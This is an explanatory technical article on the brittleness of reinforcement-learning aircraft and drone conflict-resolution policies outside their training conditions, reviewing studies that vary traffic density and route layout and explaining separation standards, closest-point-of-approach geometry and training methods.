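# Brittleness of neural aircraft conflict resolution agents outside their training scenarios

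## How learned conflict resolvers work and what it means to leave their training conditions

Air traffic conflict resolution means changing the speed, heading or altitude of aircraft early enough to keep them from coming too close to one another. Human controllers do this for airliners, and over roughly the past decade researchers have also trained neural networks to do it. The network instructs simulated aircraft over thousands of runs, and a training algorithm adjusts it towards instructions that keep them apart. Early results in simulation were good. Brittain and Wei (2019), in *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller*, reported that their network resolved 99.97% of conflicts at route intersections and 100% at a merging point, over 200 test runs on the same route layouts it had trained on.

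A neural conflict resolver is brittle if its performance falls sharply when the traffic, the weather, the data or the behaviour of other aircraft differ from what the simulator produced in training. Judging whether this has happened requires some knowledge of aviation geometry and machine learning.

### Separation, conflict and near mid-air collision

Aircraft under air traffic control must stay a minimum distance apart, called the separation minimum. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's *Section 5. Radar Separation* requires 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) en route below about 60,000 feet and 3 nautical miles in most airspace around airports. Aircraft can be closer horizontally if they are far enough apart vertically, typically 1,000 or 2,000 feet, according to *Separation Standards* on SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference. A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft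 are inside both the horizontal and vertical minima at once, according to SKYbrary's *Loss of Separation*. A two-dimensional simulation doesn't model height, so horizontal distance alone determines whether separation is lost.

Drones require much less separation. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2025) gives 50 to 200 metres as the typical requirement. It also distinguishes a conflict, which is a *predicted* loss of separation within a set look-ahead time, from an actual loss of separation. Brittain and Wei, however, call any distance under 3 nautical miles a "conflict", although by Rahman and colleagues' definition that is already a loss of separation. Some papers call a loss of separation an "intrusion".

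A near mid-air collision (NMAC) is a much closer approach. The FAA's *Section 6. Safety, Accident, and Hazard Reports* (2015) sets the threshold at 500 feet, about 150 metres, and also counts any collision hazard a crew member reports. The technical standard for TCAS, the collision warning system on airliners, uses 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, according to SKYbrary's *NMAC* (2022). Neither definition suits small drones, since 150 metres is three times a 50-metre separation minimum. Drone studies therefore use their own NMAC distances, which makes their NMAC counts hard to compare.

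Today a controller on the ground watches a whole sector of airspace and issues coordinated instructions to the aircraft in it. Rahman and colleagues note that this centralised arrangement uses the full traffic picture well but depends on infrastructure and reliable communication, and scales poorly to dense drone traffic. Alternatively, each aircraft can resolve its own conflicts. This removes the single point of failure, but each aircraft sees less of the surrounding traffic. A manoeuvre that resolves one conflict can create another with a third aircraft, whose own manoeuvre then affects a fourth.

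Automation has made limited progress in controllers' daily work. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution Space Path Planning*, attribute this to tools that controllers find opaque or poorly matched to how they work, and they say there is "a long way to go" before machine learning is used in operational control. US policy is also cautious. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in September 2026 that AI would at first give controllers information and leave the decisions to them (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy: AI Will Assist, Not Replace, Air Traffic Controllers*).

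Learned resolvers are probably easier to introduce in drone operations, where no controller issues each instruction. *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (sUAS News, 2026), a company press release, reports nearly 10,000 delivery flights a month that overlap with those of other operators, under an automated traffic management service. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), the US rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight was still under federal review on 3 December 2026. The proposed version would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to drones in some circumstances.

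### The closest point of approach

Most conflict detection begins with a simple projection: assume that both aircraft keep their present velocity, and find the moment at which they will be nearest. That moment, with the distance at it, is the closest point of approach (CPA). The aircraft under control is the ownship, and any other aircraft near it is an intruder. In Rahman and colleagues' notation the ownship sits at the origin, $\mathbf{x}_{rel}$ is the intruder's position, and $\mathbf{V}_{rel}$ is the ownship's velocity minus the intruder's. Then

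$$t_{CPA} = \frac{\mathbf{V}_{rel} \cdot \mathbf{x}_{rel}}{\|\mathbf{V}_{rel}\|^2}, \qquad \mathbf{d}_{CPA} = \mathbf{x}_{rel} - \mathbf{V}_{rel}\, t_{CPA}$$

With a separation minimum of $R$, and a projected path that passes inside it, the intruder crosses that boundary at

$$t_{in} = t_{CPA} - \frac{\sqrt{R^2 - \|\mathbf{d}_{CPA}\|^2}}{\|\mathbf{V}_{rel}\|}$$

There is a conflict if the length of $\mathbf{d}_{CPA}$ is less than $R$ and $t_{in}$ is less than the look-ahead time.

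If a drone has an intruder 600 metres ahead and 40 metres to the side, closing at 20 m/s along the drone's direction of flight, the relative position is (600, 40) and the relative velocity is (20, 0), so $t_{CPA}$ is 12,000 / 400 = 30 seconds. The two aircraft will then be 40 metres apart. With a 50-metre minimum, the square root is $\sqrt{50^2 - 40^2} = 30$ metres, which the pair covers in 1.5 seconds, so separation will be lost after 28.5 seconds. A detector with a 60-second look-ahead reports the conflict immediately, while one with a 20-second look-ahead reports it 8.5 seconds later.

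The drone needs 10 more metres of clearance and has 30 seconds to gain them, so a sideways speed of a third of a metre per second, away from the intruder, is enough. Some hand-written resolvers make essentially this calculation. The Modified Voltage Potential method, one of two that Rahman and colleagues tested, computes the missing distance at the closest point of approach, divides it by the time left, and adds the result to the ownship's velocity along the line between the two aircraft.

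But small margins also make conflict predictions more sensitive to small changes and errors. If an intruder flying at 10 m/s turns by two degrees, it drifts about 10 metres sideways in the same 30 seconds, which either clears the conflict or reduces the miss distance to about 30 metres. A 10-metre error in the reported position has the same effect on the prediction. Neither would matter much with the airliners' margin of 5 nautical miles.

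The constant-velocity assumption is common in drone avoidance. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026) uses it as an approximate model of an intruder that is unaware of the drone and non-cooperative, meaning it does not share its position or intent, or takes no part in resolving conflicts. The assumption misses any conflict that a planned turn will create.

### How training produces a policy

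A learned resolver uses much the same quantities, but it learns its rule for choosing a manoeuvre by trial and error, through reinforcement learning, instead of following one written by a person. This rule is called a policy. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy as a mapping from what an aircraft observes to a probability for each action open to it.

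Brittain and Wei's system shows the loop at its simplest. Every 12 seconds of simulated time, the network receives an observation for each aircraft: its speed, acceleration, route, distance to its exit and distance to the intersection, along with similar figures for a few neighbours. The network then selects one of three actions, which are to fly at minimum cruise speed, hold the current speed, or fly at maximum cruise speed. The simulator moves all the aircraft forward by 12 seconds and returns a reward. If $d$ is the distance in nautical miles to the nearest other aircraft, the reward is

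$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & d < 3 \\ -0.1 + 0.005\,d & 3 \le d < 10 \\ 0 & d \ge 10 \end{cases}$$

An aircraft just outside the minimum thus loses 0.085 per step, and one just inside it loses 1. The penalty is the same at every distance under 3 nautical miles, so at any single step an approach to 2.9 miles is penalized as much as a collision. The loop repeats from the first aircraft's entry into the sector until the last of 30 has left, which completes one episode. Training on the three-route layout took 20,000 episodes, or a little under four days.

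A decision to hold speed may look harmless for several minutes before it causes a loss of separation, so the penalty arrives late. The network therefore has a second output, the value function $V(s)$, which estimates the total future reward from situation $s$ under the current policy. This total discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a penalty five minutes (25 steps) away still counts for 78% of its size. After an episode, the algorithm subtracts the predicted value from the return $R$ that followed the action to get the advantage, $A = R - V(s)$. A positive advantage means that the action turned out better than expected, and the update makes it more probable in similar situations; a negative advantage makes it less probable.

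One lucky episode could push the policy too far. Brittain and Wei therefore used the objective from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. Let $\rho$ be the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The update maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

with $\epsilon$ = 0.2. If slowing down had a probability of 0.50 and a positive advantage, the objective stops improving once the probability reaches 0.60, and the algorithm has to gather new experience before it can go further. When training ends, the researchers freeze the network's weights. From then on only the policy output matters.

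All of the experience in this loop comes from the simulator, which in much of the research is BlueSky, an open-source program from Delft University of Technology that simulates conventional and drone traffic faster than real time. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) used it to test a newer kind of policy, language models that issue manoeuvres to drones. In *BlueSky-Gym*, Groot, Leto and colleagues built seven standard training tasks on BlueSky, including descending to a runway and merging into a stream of arrivals. They complain that research groups mostly build their own scenarios from scratch, with different traffic densities and aircraft models, which makes results hard to compare. Their tasks generate a new random situation for every episode, because networks trained on a fixed set of scenarios often memorise a sequence of actions that happens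 to work there.

### One network for many aircraft

A sector may hold thirty aircraft at one moment and twelve at another. Training a separate network for each would be slow, and it would be unstable because the other networks would keep changing while each one learned. The usual solution is to train one network on the pooled experience of all the aircraft and then give each aircraft a copy. Each copy receives its own aircraft's observation, so the copies can select different actions. Researchers call this centralised learning with decentralised execution. In Brittain and Wei's version, when two aircraft come too close, both receive the penalty and aircraft elsewhere in the sector do not, which encourages the pair to cooperate.

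Every neighbour an aircraft met during training ran the same policy, so two copies can learn a convention, such as the aircraft nearer the crossing speeding up while the other slows down. Nothing in training penalises them for relying on this convention, but an intruder under other control may not follow it.

A standard network also needs an input of fixed length, whereas the number of intruders varies. One remedy is to list only the nearest few. Brittain and Wei used three, after removing aircraft that had already passed the intersection or were on routes that did not conflict. The list is simple, but the designer has to choose its length, and the policy receives no information about a fourth intruder even if it is relevant. Distance is also an imperfect guide to relevance. A nearby aircraft may clear the crossing well before the ownship arrives, while a more distant one may reach it at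 the same time as the ownship.

Brittain, Yang and Wei (2020), in *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance*, replaced the list with attention, a mechanism from machine translation. The network computes a relevance score for every intruder from the ownship's data $s$ and the intruder's data $h_i$, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average:

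$$\eta_i = \frac{\exp(s^\top W h_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s^\top W h_j)}, \qquad c = \sum_i \eta_i h_i$$

The matrix $W$ is learned, and $c$ has the same length for two intruders or for fifty, so the policy can take any number of intruders as input. But a policy trained among ten intruders may not act well among fifty. Because $c$ is an average, it also carries little direct information about the number of intruders. If every intruder were duplicated exactly, $c$ would not change. Real intruders are never exact duplicates, but a policy still has to infer crowding from $c$ indirectly.

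### Outside the training data

The training algorithm improves a network's average score over the situations that the simulated aircraft encountered. Two networks that produce the same outputs in all of those situations get the same score, however much their outputs differ in other situations.

An invented example makes the mechanism visible. Suppose that a policy either turns or holds course, and that the network's preference for turning is $f(v) = 0.1v - 1$, where $v$ is the closing speed in m/s. The usual logistic function converts a preference of zero into even odds. All closing speeds in training were 20 m/s or less. Now consider a second network with one extra term:

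$$g(v) = 0.1v - 1 - 0.3\,\max(0,\, v - 20)$$

Up to 20 m/s the extra term is zero, so $f$ and $g$ behave identically in every training episode. At 30 m/s, the first network has an 88% probability of turning and the second has a 27% probability. Training could not have corrected the second network, because the extra term's coefficient has zero gradient throughout the training range and therefore stays at its initial value of 0.3. Terms of this shape are common in neural networks, and Brittain and Wei's network had them in every hidden layer.

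A policy may still respond sensibly to a situation that training did not cover if the situation is close to familiar ones or the right response continues a trend established in training. But good training results do not show whether a network will do so, and its output gives no warning when it will not, because the action probabilities sum to one for any input. Errors can also compound, since a poor action takes the aircraft somewhere that competent flying in training never led, making the next observation even less familiar. If aircraft share a network, all those in a similar position make the same mistake.

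The training conditions are the range of traffic, layouts, weather, data quality and behaviour that the simulator produced. Designers choose some of these conditions deliberately and others for convenience. In Brittain, Yang and Wei's simulations, every aircraft was an Airbus A320, none could leave its route, and each had exact data on all the others. Any difference between the training conditions and the conditions in use is a distribution shift.

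| Kind of shift | What differs from training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Density or mix of aircraft | Drones enter a route twice as often |
| Layout | Routes, crossings, shape of the sector | Two routes cross at 30 degrees instead of 90 |
| Dynamics | How aircraft move and respond | Wind, or a delay before a manoeuvre starts |
| Observation | Quality of the data that reach the policy | Position errors, late or missing reports |
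| Other agents' behaviour | How the surrounding aircraft act | An intruder keeps its speed when the policy expects it to slow |
| Deliberate attack | Inputs that someone has altered on purpose | A small false offset in a reported position |

A test can add aircraft without making traffic denser. Brittain, Yang and Wei varied the number of aircraft per episode from 10 to 100 and found steady performance, but the aircraft entered at the same intervals as before. The larger episodes therefore had a longer stream of equally dense traffic, which is a much milder test than a crowded sector.

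Behaviour covers several situations that call for different responses. A non-compliant aircraft receives an instruction and does not follow it, whereas a non-cooperative one may never have been part of the system. Two operators' drones may also all resolve conflicts competently, but by different rules. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) examines this last case by pairing fleets with learned, rule-based and random policies.

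An adversarial perturbation is a small, bounded change to the inputs, chosen because it makes the network act badly. Sensor noise is random and mostly harmless, so testing with random noise of the same size reveals little about how the network will respond to an attack. One common defence is to add disturbances during training, which produces a robust policy. A nominal policy is trained only on clean inputs. Adding disturbances effectively widens the training conditions, but the robust policy still has limits.

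### Performance drop and shortfall

The drop in a policy's performance between its training conditions and new ones is a useful measure of brittleness, but it mixes two causes. The new conditions may be unfamiliar to the policy, harder for any policy, or both. Denser traffic is the clearest case. Ten aircraft form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so the policy faces more encounters and can perform worse overall even if it handles each one as well as it did before.

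Separating the causes takes a second policy, one that trained in the new conditions. The shortfall is how much worse the original policy does there than this second one. With invented figures, in NMACs per 1,000 flights, suppose that the original policy trained in light traffic and has a rate of 2 there:

| New conditions | Original policy | Policy trained for these conditions | Performance drop | Shortfall |
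|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 10 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Different route layout | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The drop overstates how brittle this policy is in dense traffic. A policy trained for dense traffic would do almost as badly, so 7 of the 8 additional NMACs reflect harder conditions and only one reflects unfamiliarity. The new layout produces a smaller drop but a much larger shortfall. It is easier to fly in, so the drop hides part of the damage from unfamiliarity. In general, the drop minus the shortfall equals the rate of the policy trained for the new conditions, measured in those conditions, minus the original policy's rate in the old ones. This difference roughly measures how much harder the new conditions are.

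The comparison depends on how well the second policy was trained. That policy should have the same kind of network and the same amount of training as the first, and ideally several training runs, since runs with different random starts can give noticeably different policies. If training in the hard conditions went badly, the shortfall will look too small and can even be negative. Many experiments include no second policy, so their results give only the drop. Neither difference is enough for an operator, because a policy with a shortfall of 1 in dense traffic still has 10 NMACs per 1,000 flights.

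## A drone policy trained at one traffic density and tested at others

Traffic density is one of the few training conditions that a researcher can change without changing the rest of the simulator. Moving a policy to another sector usually changes both the routes and the density. In *Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training of reinforcement learning*, Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2024) varied only the density. They tested drone policies in traffic of 25 to 300 aircraft per square nautical mile, including one policy trained at 2,000. They also trained policies at the test densities, so their results give an idea of how far a policy falls short of one trained at the test density, as well as how much its performance drops when the density changes.

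Losses of separation are rare even in simulated traffic, so most of the data from a training run contain none, and the algorithm has little to learn from. Denser traffic makes losses more common. Groot and colleagues therefore expected a policy trained in dense traffic to do better than one trained in lighter traffic, even when both were tested in the lighter traffic.

### Sixteen layers of cruising drones

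The simulated airspace is a disc 6 km across and 800 feet high, divided into 16 layers of 50 feet. Each layer allows headings within a 45-degree range, so eight layers cover the full circle and all 16 cover it twice. Short trips use the lower layers and long trips use the upper ones. Drones in the same layer fly in similar directions, so they close on each other slowly. Changing layers is harder because a drone has to pass through traffic heading in other directions.

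The simulator sends about 5% of the drones to a layer in the other half of the stack, and only these drones follow the policy. The others cruise in a straight line at 10 m/s. The separation minimum is 50 metres horizontally and applies only between drones in the same layer.

At a density of 25, the disc holds 206 drones, about 10 of which are changing layers. At 300, it holds 2,473, with 124 changing layers. These densities count all 16 layers together, so traffic within each layer is much sparser than they imply. An average layer has 13 drones spread over 28 square kilometres at a density of 25, and about 155 at 300. At 2,000, which nobody expects in practice, it would have about 1,030, or one drone for every square 166 metres on a side.

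Groot and colleagues trained their policies with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns repeatedly from stored experience and rewards varied actions to encourage exploration. At each step, the policy sets the drone's heading, horizontal speed (5 to 15 m/s) and vertical speed. The vertical speed ranges from zero to 5 m/s towards the target layer and never away from it, so even a policy that acts at random will eventually get the drone there. The policy can also make the drone level off and wait.

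The policy receives four numbers about its own drone and nine about each of three intruders. The simulator picks the three from the aircraft within 556 metres that lie between the drone and its target altitude. It ranks them by urgency, with existing losses of separation first, then conflicts, then the shortest time to the closest point of approach. The reward is −0.25 per time step for every aircraft inside the separation minimum, and zero otherwise. It does not penalise delay, extra distance or the number of conflicts.

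### Each policy at its own density

In the first experiment, Groot and colleagues tested each policy at the density it had trained for and compared it with a shortest-way-out rule, a version of the Modified Voltage Potential method. Under this rule, a drone flies straight to the target layer at 2.5 m/s until it detects a conflict, then makes the smallest velocity change that resolves it. The rates below are losses of separation per 1,000 layer changes.

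| Aircraft per square nautical mile | Shortest-way-out rule | Learned policy | Policy relative to rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.64 | 4.97 | +87.5% |
| 50 | 2.77 | 5.17 | +86.3% |
| 100 | 7.73 | 6.40 | −17.3% |
| 150 | 12.3 | 12.0 | −2.5% |
| 200 | 18.2 | 20.4 | +12.3% |
| 300 | 35.0 | 24.5 | −29.9% |

Groot and colleagues conclude that learning scales better with density than the rule does, and the results at the lowest and highest densities support them. Between 25 and 300, the rule's loss rate rises thirteenfold, slightly faster than the density itself, while the learned policies' rate rises fivefold. But the learned policies are slightly better than the rule at 150, worse at 200 and much better at 300. Nothing about traffic at 200 obviously explains this, and differences between training runs could well be the cause, so the table doesn't show exactly where the learned policies begin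 to outperform the rule. The percentages also exaggerate the difference in light traffic. The 87.5% excess at 25 is 2.3 extra losses per 1,000 layer changes, while the 29.9% reduction at 300 is 10.5 fewer.

Each policy in this table was tested under the conditions it was trained in, so the fivefold rise comes from harder traffic, not from brittleness.

The learned policy does worst against the rule where the task is easiest, likely because it gets too little useful data there. Only losses of separation carry any reward signal. Training levelled off after roughly 20,000 layer changes in the runs at densities of 100, 200 and 300. At the final rates in the table, that many layer changes would contain about 100 losses of separation at a density of 25 and about 490 at 300. An untrained policy has more losses than this at first, but still fewer at 25 than at 300. The rule needs no training data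 because it relies on geometry.

The learned policies also had more conflicts than the rule did. The reward does not favour small manoeuvres, and a drone that swerves widely crosses the paths of more aircraft.

### Policies moved to other densities

In the second experiment, Groot and colleagues tested policies trained at densities of 25, 300 and 2,000 at all six test densities. The policy trained at 25 did badly in dense traffic. Its layer changes took longer as the density rose, unlike those of the other two, and Groot and colleagues infer that it was loitering, slowing its climb or descent and waiting in a layer until the way ahead was clear.

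A rough calculation shows why waiting works in one setting and fails in the other. Suppose a loitering drone's velocity differs by 10 m/s from that of the traffic around it. With a minimum separation of 50 metres, it sweeps a strip 100 metres wide relative to that traffic, or 1,000 square metres every second. If it did nothing to avoid the traffic, it would lose separation about once every 37 minutes at a density of 25 and every 3 minutes at 300. Waiting carries little risk in the traffic the policy trained in, so training would not have discouraged it. The policy also flew faster horizontally than the other two at every density, so waiting was not the only difference between them.

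The policy trained at 2,000 did much better. It had fewer losses of separation than the policies trained at the test densities, and fewer than the shortest-way-out rule except in the lightest traffic, where the two were about equal. Groot and colleagues attribute this to the conflicts and losses in its training. These were more frequent, which gave the algorithm more to learn from, and more varied, because a drone in dense traffic is often in conflict with several aircraft at once.

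Groot and colleagues support the second reason by comparing the policy trained at 2,000 with the one trained at 300. The two performed about equally up to a density of 150, but above that the one trained at 2,000 did better. Conflicts with several intruders become more common as density rises, so it probably did better because it had more practice with them. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not score conflicts with one intruder separately from conflicts with several.

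The policies trained in denser traffic also had fewer conflicts in total, although the reward function has no term for conflicts. In dense traffic, a manoeuvre that creates a second conflict often leads to a loss of separation soon afterwards, which lowers the reward. In light traffic, such manoeuvres seldom lead to a penalty.

The policy trained at a density of 2,000 has a negative shortfall relative to policies trained at the test density, meaning it performs better than they do. All these policies have the same kind of network, so training at 100 could in principle have produced the better behaviour at 100. It did not, probably because losses of separation were too rare at that density. A policy can therefore have no shortfall by this measure and still perform well below what its network could achieve.

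At densities of 25 and 50, the policy trained at 2,000 no longer had fewer losses of separation than the rule. Its losses were also more severe than in denser traffic, meaning that the aircraft came closer together. Groot and colleagues suggest that there may be a lower limit to the traffic density at which such a policy can safely be used, but they do not settle on a cause. One possible cause is the list of three intruders. Within the 556-metre search radius, an average layer holds about 35 drones at a density of 2,000 and 0.4 at a density of 25. The list was almost always full of urgent cases in training, but in light traffic it must often be partly empty.

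The cruising drones in the simulation never react, so a bad manoeuvre cannot set off a chain of others. Two drones controlled by the policy interact only if they happen to meet while both are changing layers. Groot and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to this nearly single-agent problem. They also spread the traffic evenly, whereas real delivery traffic would cluster around depots and popular routes, so one flight could pass through several densities. All the drones have the same performance, modelled on a small DJI quadcopter, and there are no obstacles.

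### When all the aircraft manoeuvre

Two years earlier, the same group at Delft University of Technology tested a policy in traffic where every aircraft reacts. In *Distributed Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning*, Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2022) put all their drones at one altitude and gave each a copy of the same policy, again trained with soft actor-critic. They trained it with 576 drones in the air at once and tested it with 288, 576 and 863. The densest test had 6 drones per square nautical mile in a single layer, whereas 25 per square nautical mile in the layered airspace is only 1.6 per layer.

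When it controlled both heading and speed, the policy had fewer losses of separation than the Modified Voltage Potential method in the lightest traffic, about as many at the training density, and more above it. The table above shows the opposite pattern, with learned policies overtaking the geometric rule as density increased. Each of those policies had trained at the density it was tested at, while this one had trained at only one density. The designs differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that learned policies can handle dense traffic if they have trained in it.

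The policy's learned behaviour helps to explain the failure. It turned right in almost every conflict, which works as a simple convention when two drones meet. It also steered away early from nearby aircraft that were not yet in conflict. This caution prevented losses when there was enough space, but in dense traffic a manoeuvre that tries to avoid every neighbour may resolve none of the conflicts. Ribeiro and colleagues also point to the policy's input, which described only the four nearest aircraft. They advise training at the density of intended use or higher, but did not test this by training a policy at their highest density.

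An avoidance system that learned nothing from simulated traffic can still fail when traffic is dense. *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2019) starts with a table of the best action for every encounter between two aircraft, computed from a mathematical model. When several intruders were near, the system chose the action whose worst result against any one of them was least bad. At 40 take-offs per square kilometre per hour, it had 8.18 NMACs (approaches within 150 metres) per 1,000 flight hours, compared with 57.57 without avoidance. At 60 take-offs, it had 92.32, more than the 85.52 without avoidance.

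The cause was a feedback loop that Groot and colleagues' simulation could not produce. The system reacted to every intruder, so its aircraft took winding routes, on average 3.1 times the direct distance at 40 take-offs and 7.7 times at 60. Longer flights keep more aircraft in the air at once, and the added crowding causes more detours. Because the policy partly determines the density in such a system, a designer can't simply look up the density of use and train for it. Adding a neural network that learned corrections to the table reduced the rate at 60 take-offs to 17.42, with routes 1.6 times the direct distance. The corrected system alerted less often, which kept the airspace emptier.

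Another test shows how much the network's design can matter. Mollinga and van Hoof (2020), in *An Autonomous Free Airspace En-route Controller using Deep Reinforcement Learning Techniques*, trained a controller for airliners crossing a circle of airspace 300 km wide. They created aircraft in pairs that would collide if the controller did nothing, with at most 10 aircraft present at a time. The test simulated 24 hours of traffic at the level of the Maastricht control centre, one of Europe's busiest, and then at 1.5 times that level. The controller used a graph network, which passes information between aircraft. One version averaged the information from an aircraft's neighbours, and the other weighted it by learned attention.

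| Version | Traffic | Most aircraft at once | Crashes in 24 hours | Potential conflicts resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Normal | 25 | 5 | 85.6% |
| Averaging | 1.5 times normal | 35 | 8 | 82.9% |
| Attention | Normal | 25 | 0 | 89.8% |
| Attention | 1.5 times normal | 35 | 1 | 88.1% |

The results are medians over 25 runs from five separately trained networks, which makes them steadier than most in this field. "Normal" traffic already peaked at two and a half times the training maximum, so the apparently small drop is between two unfamiliar densities, with no result from familiar traffic for comparison. The number of unresolved pairs also rises more sharply than the percentage, because there are more flights. About 1,300 flights a day make 650 pairs, so 10.2% unresolved is around 66 pairs; at 1.5 times the traffic, 11.9% is around 116. Mollinga and van Hoof attribute the averaging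 version's weakness to the loss of information about individual aircraft when there are many neighbours. Its aircraft sometimes flew in spirals to stay clear of one another.

### Raising the density in stages

If a policy learns more from dense traffic, a designer could train it on dense traffic from the start or increase the density gradually. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach, which researchers call a curriculum. Its simulated airliner has to reach a waypoint in a square of airspace 400 km wide, crossing the routes of intruders that hold a fixed heading and speed. Training has 12 stages. The first has 3 intruders and counts a loss of separation when aircraft come within 4.5 km of each other. Each later stage adds 3 intruders and 0.5 km to that distance, up to 36 intruders and 10 km. The policy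 moves to the next stage when it has succeeded in 90 of its last 100 episodes.

The policy is a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators. It starts with random noise and removes the noise in ten steps to produce a score for each of 27 combinations of turn, speed change and level change. Li and colleagues chose it because it can represent several possible manoeuvres for one conflict, such as a left turn and a descent, where many policies converge on one.

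They tested the trained policy with 24, 36 and 48 intruders, for 1,000 episodes each. NMACs, here approaches within 200 metres at the same level, ended none of the episodes at 24, 0.3% at 36 and 1.2% at 48. The last figure comes from traffic a third denser than the final training stage. A fourfold increase for a third more traffic looks steep, although it rests on 3 episodes against 12. At 48 intruders they also tested versions with one part of the design removed:

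| Version | Reached the waypoint | Lost separation | NMAC | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94.1% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Hardest traffic from the start | 87.6% | 6.4% | 2.9% | 9.5% |
| Curriculum, but no diffusion model | 89.2% | 12.3% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

The curriculum more than halved the NMAC rate, but it doesn't fully explain the result in dense traffic, since removing the diffusion model reduced safety more than removing the curriculum did. It is also unclear whether rising density was the useful part of the curriculum, because the required separation rose at the same time. As in the layered airspace, no intruder ever reacts.

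Groot and colleagues' best policy, however, trained at 2,000 without any such build-up. The difference may be due to the task. Their drones can never move away from the target layer, so every attempt ends in arrival and the policy only has to learn to avoid others on the way. The airliner must also find its waypoint, so when its policy started in the hardest traffic, it had to learn navigation and avoidance together. The share of episodes that ran out of time doubled, which suggests that navigation suffered too.

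### Training harder than the conditions of use

Groot and colleagues recommend training on scenarios much more complex than those expected in use, even unrealistic ones. They add that other fields should test this approach before anyone treats it as general. At least one test outside aviation suggests the opposite. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) made 60 variants of the video games PacMan, Pong and Breakout. In some they changed how the ghosts or the opponent's paddle behaved, and in others they added noise to the game's rules, so that a move occasionally led somewhere the normal game would not allow. In several cases, agents trained in the normal game scored higher in the noisy game than agents trained in the noisy game. The title refers to the idea that a beginner may learn tennis better indoors, even if the match will be played in the wind.

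Bono and colleagues found that the result depended on what the agents had explored. The agents trained in the clean game did as well or better when both groups had tried similar actions in similar situations, but they did worse when the clean game had left out situations that the noisy one contained. The drone policy trained at 25 fits the second case, because its training rarely put it among several intruders at once.

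These were simple games, and most of the agents used lookup tables instead of neural networks, so the result is only a caution for aircraft. Still, it shows that training can be made harder in two different ways. Extra drones produce more of the events that a policy has to learn about, and each loss of separation still follows fairly directly from what the drones did. Random disturbance can loosen the link between an action and its outcome. Density is therefore probably among the safer things to exaggerate in training, but exaggerating wind or faulty position data would need separate evidence.

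## A policy trained in one sector and tested in three others

A designer who is unsure how dense traffic will be can train at a higher density than expected. The same approach does not work for route layouts, because sectors differ in the number of routes and in the position, angle and spacing of the crossings, and no single number ranks them by difficulty. Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021) ran an early direct test of a change of layout in *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*. They trained a policy for airliners on A, the simplest of four layouts, and then ran it on B, C and D without further training. The same kind of policy had been almost perfect on A, but between 14% and 22% of aircraft lost separation in the new sectors, even though they entered at the same intervals as in training.

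### A network that fits any sector

The policy is D2MAV-A, the attention-based system that Brittain and colleagues built in 2020. As in Brittain and Wei's earlier system, each aircraft has its own copy of the policy, which chooses among three speed instructions. Two aircraft can therefore stay apart at a crossing only by reaching it at different times.

In the original version, the network receives five numbers about the ownship: its distance to the sector exit, speed, acceleration, route number and the separation minimum. It receives seven about each intruder. Four are the intruder's distance to the exit, speed, acceleration and route number, and the other three are the distance between the two aircraft and the distance of each from the point where their routes cross. A layer of 128 units processes each aircraft's data, and attention combines the intruders into one vector. The network joins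 this vector to the ownship's data and passes the result through two layers of 256 units. It outputs a probability for each of the three actions and the value estimate used in training.

The intruder's data includes the distances to the crossing, so the network can run in any sector. A sector with six crossings needs no more inputs than a sector with one, because a crossing only enters the calculation when an intruder is heading for it.

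The route number transfers less well between sectors, because route 2 in one is unrelated to route 2 in another. Guo and colleagues' inputs use location and heading instead, but these can also tie a policy to its training layout. On A, an aircraft at a given location is always on the same route with the same crossing ahead, so the network could learn to respond to the location instead of the geometry of the encounter. In another sector, the same coordinates might be just short of a crossing. Guo and colleagues didn't investigate whether this caused the failures, but training on one layout would not have penalised the network for relying on location.

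### Failure rates in the new sectors

The score is the number of aircraft that leave the sector without coming within 3 nautical miles of another. The maximum appears to be 30, which is the number of aircraft per run in Brittain and colleagues' tests and the highest average score in this test. The table gives the unmodified policy's scores, with the share of aircraft that failed, assuming a maximum of 30, in brackets. The columns show the time between aircraft entering the same route.

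| Layout | 6 to 10 minutes | 3 to 6 minutes, as in training | 2.6 to 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 27.40 (8.7%) | 24.60 (18.0%) | 22.60 (24.7%) |
| C | 28.00 (6.7%) | 25.69 (14.4%) | 18.80 (37.3%) |
| D | 26.17 (12.8%) | 23.48 (21.7%) | 20.87 (30.4%) |

A loss of separation involves at least two aircraft, so most failures come in pairs, and the 5.4 failed aircraft per run on B correspond to about 2.7 losses of separation. An aircraft's run ends when it loses separation. If the simulator removes it at that point, the remaining aircraft have less traffic to avoid, and the failure rates are somewhat too low.

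The results at the widest spacing are the clearest evidence that layout matters by itself. This traffic was lighter than anything in training, yet 7% to 13% of aircraft still failed. In Brittain and colleagues' test on A, at the denser training spacing, about 0.03% failed.

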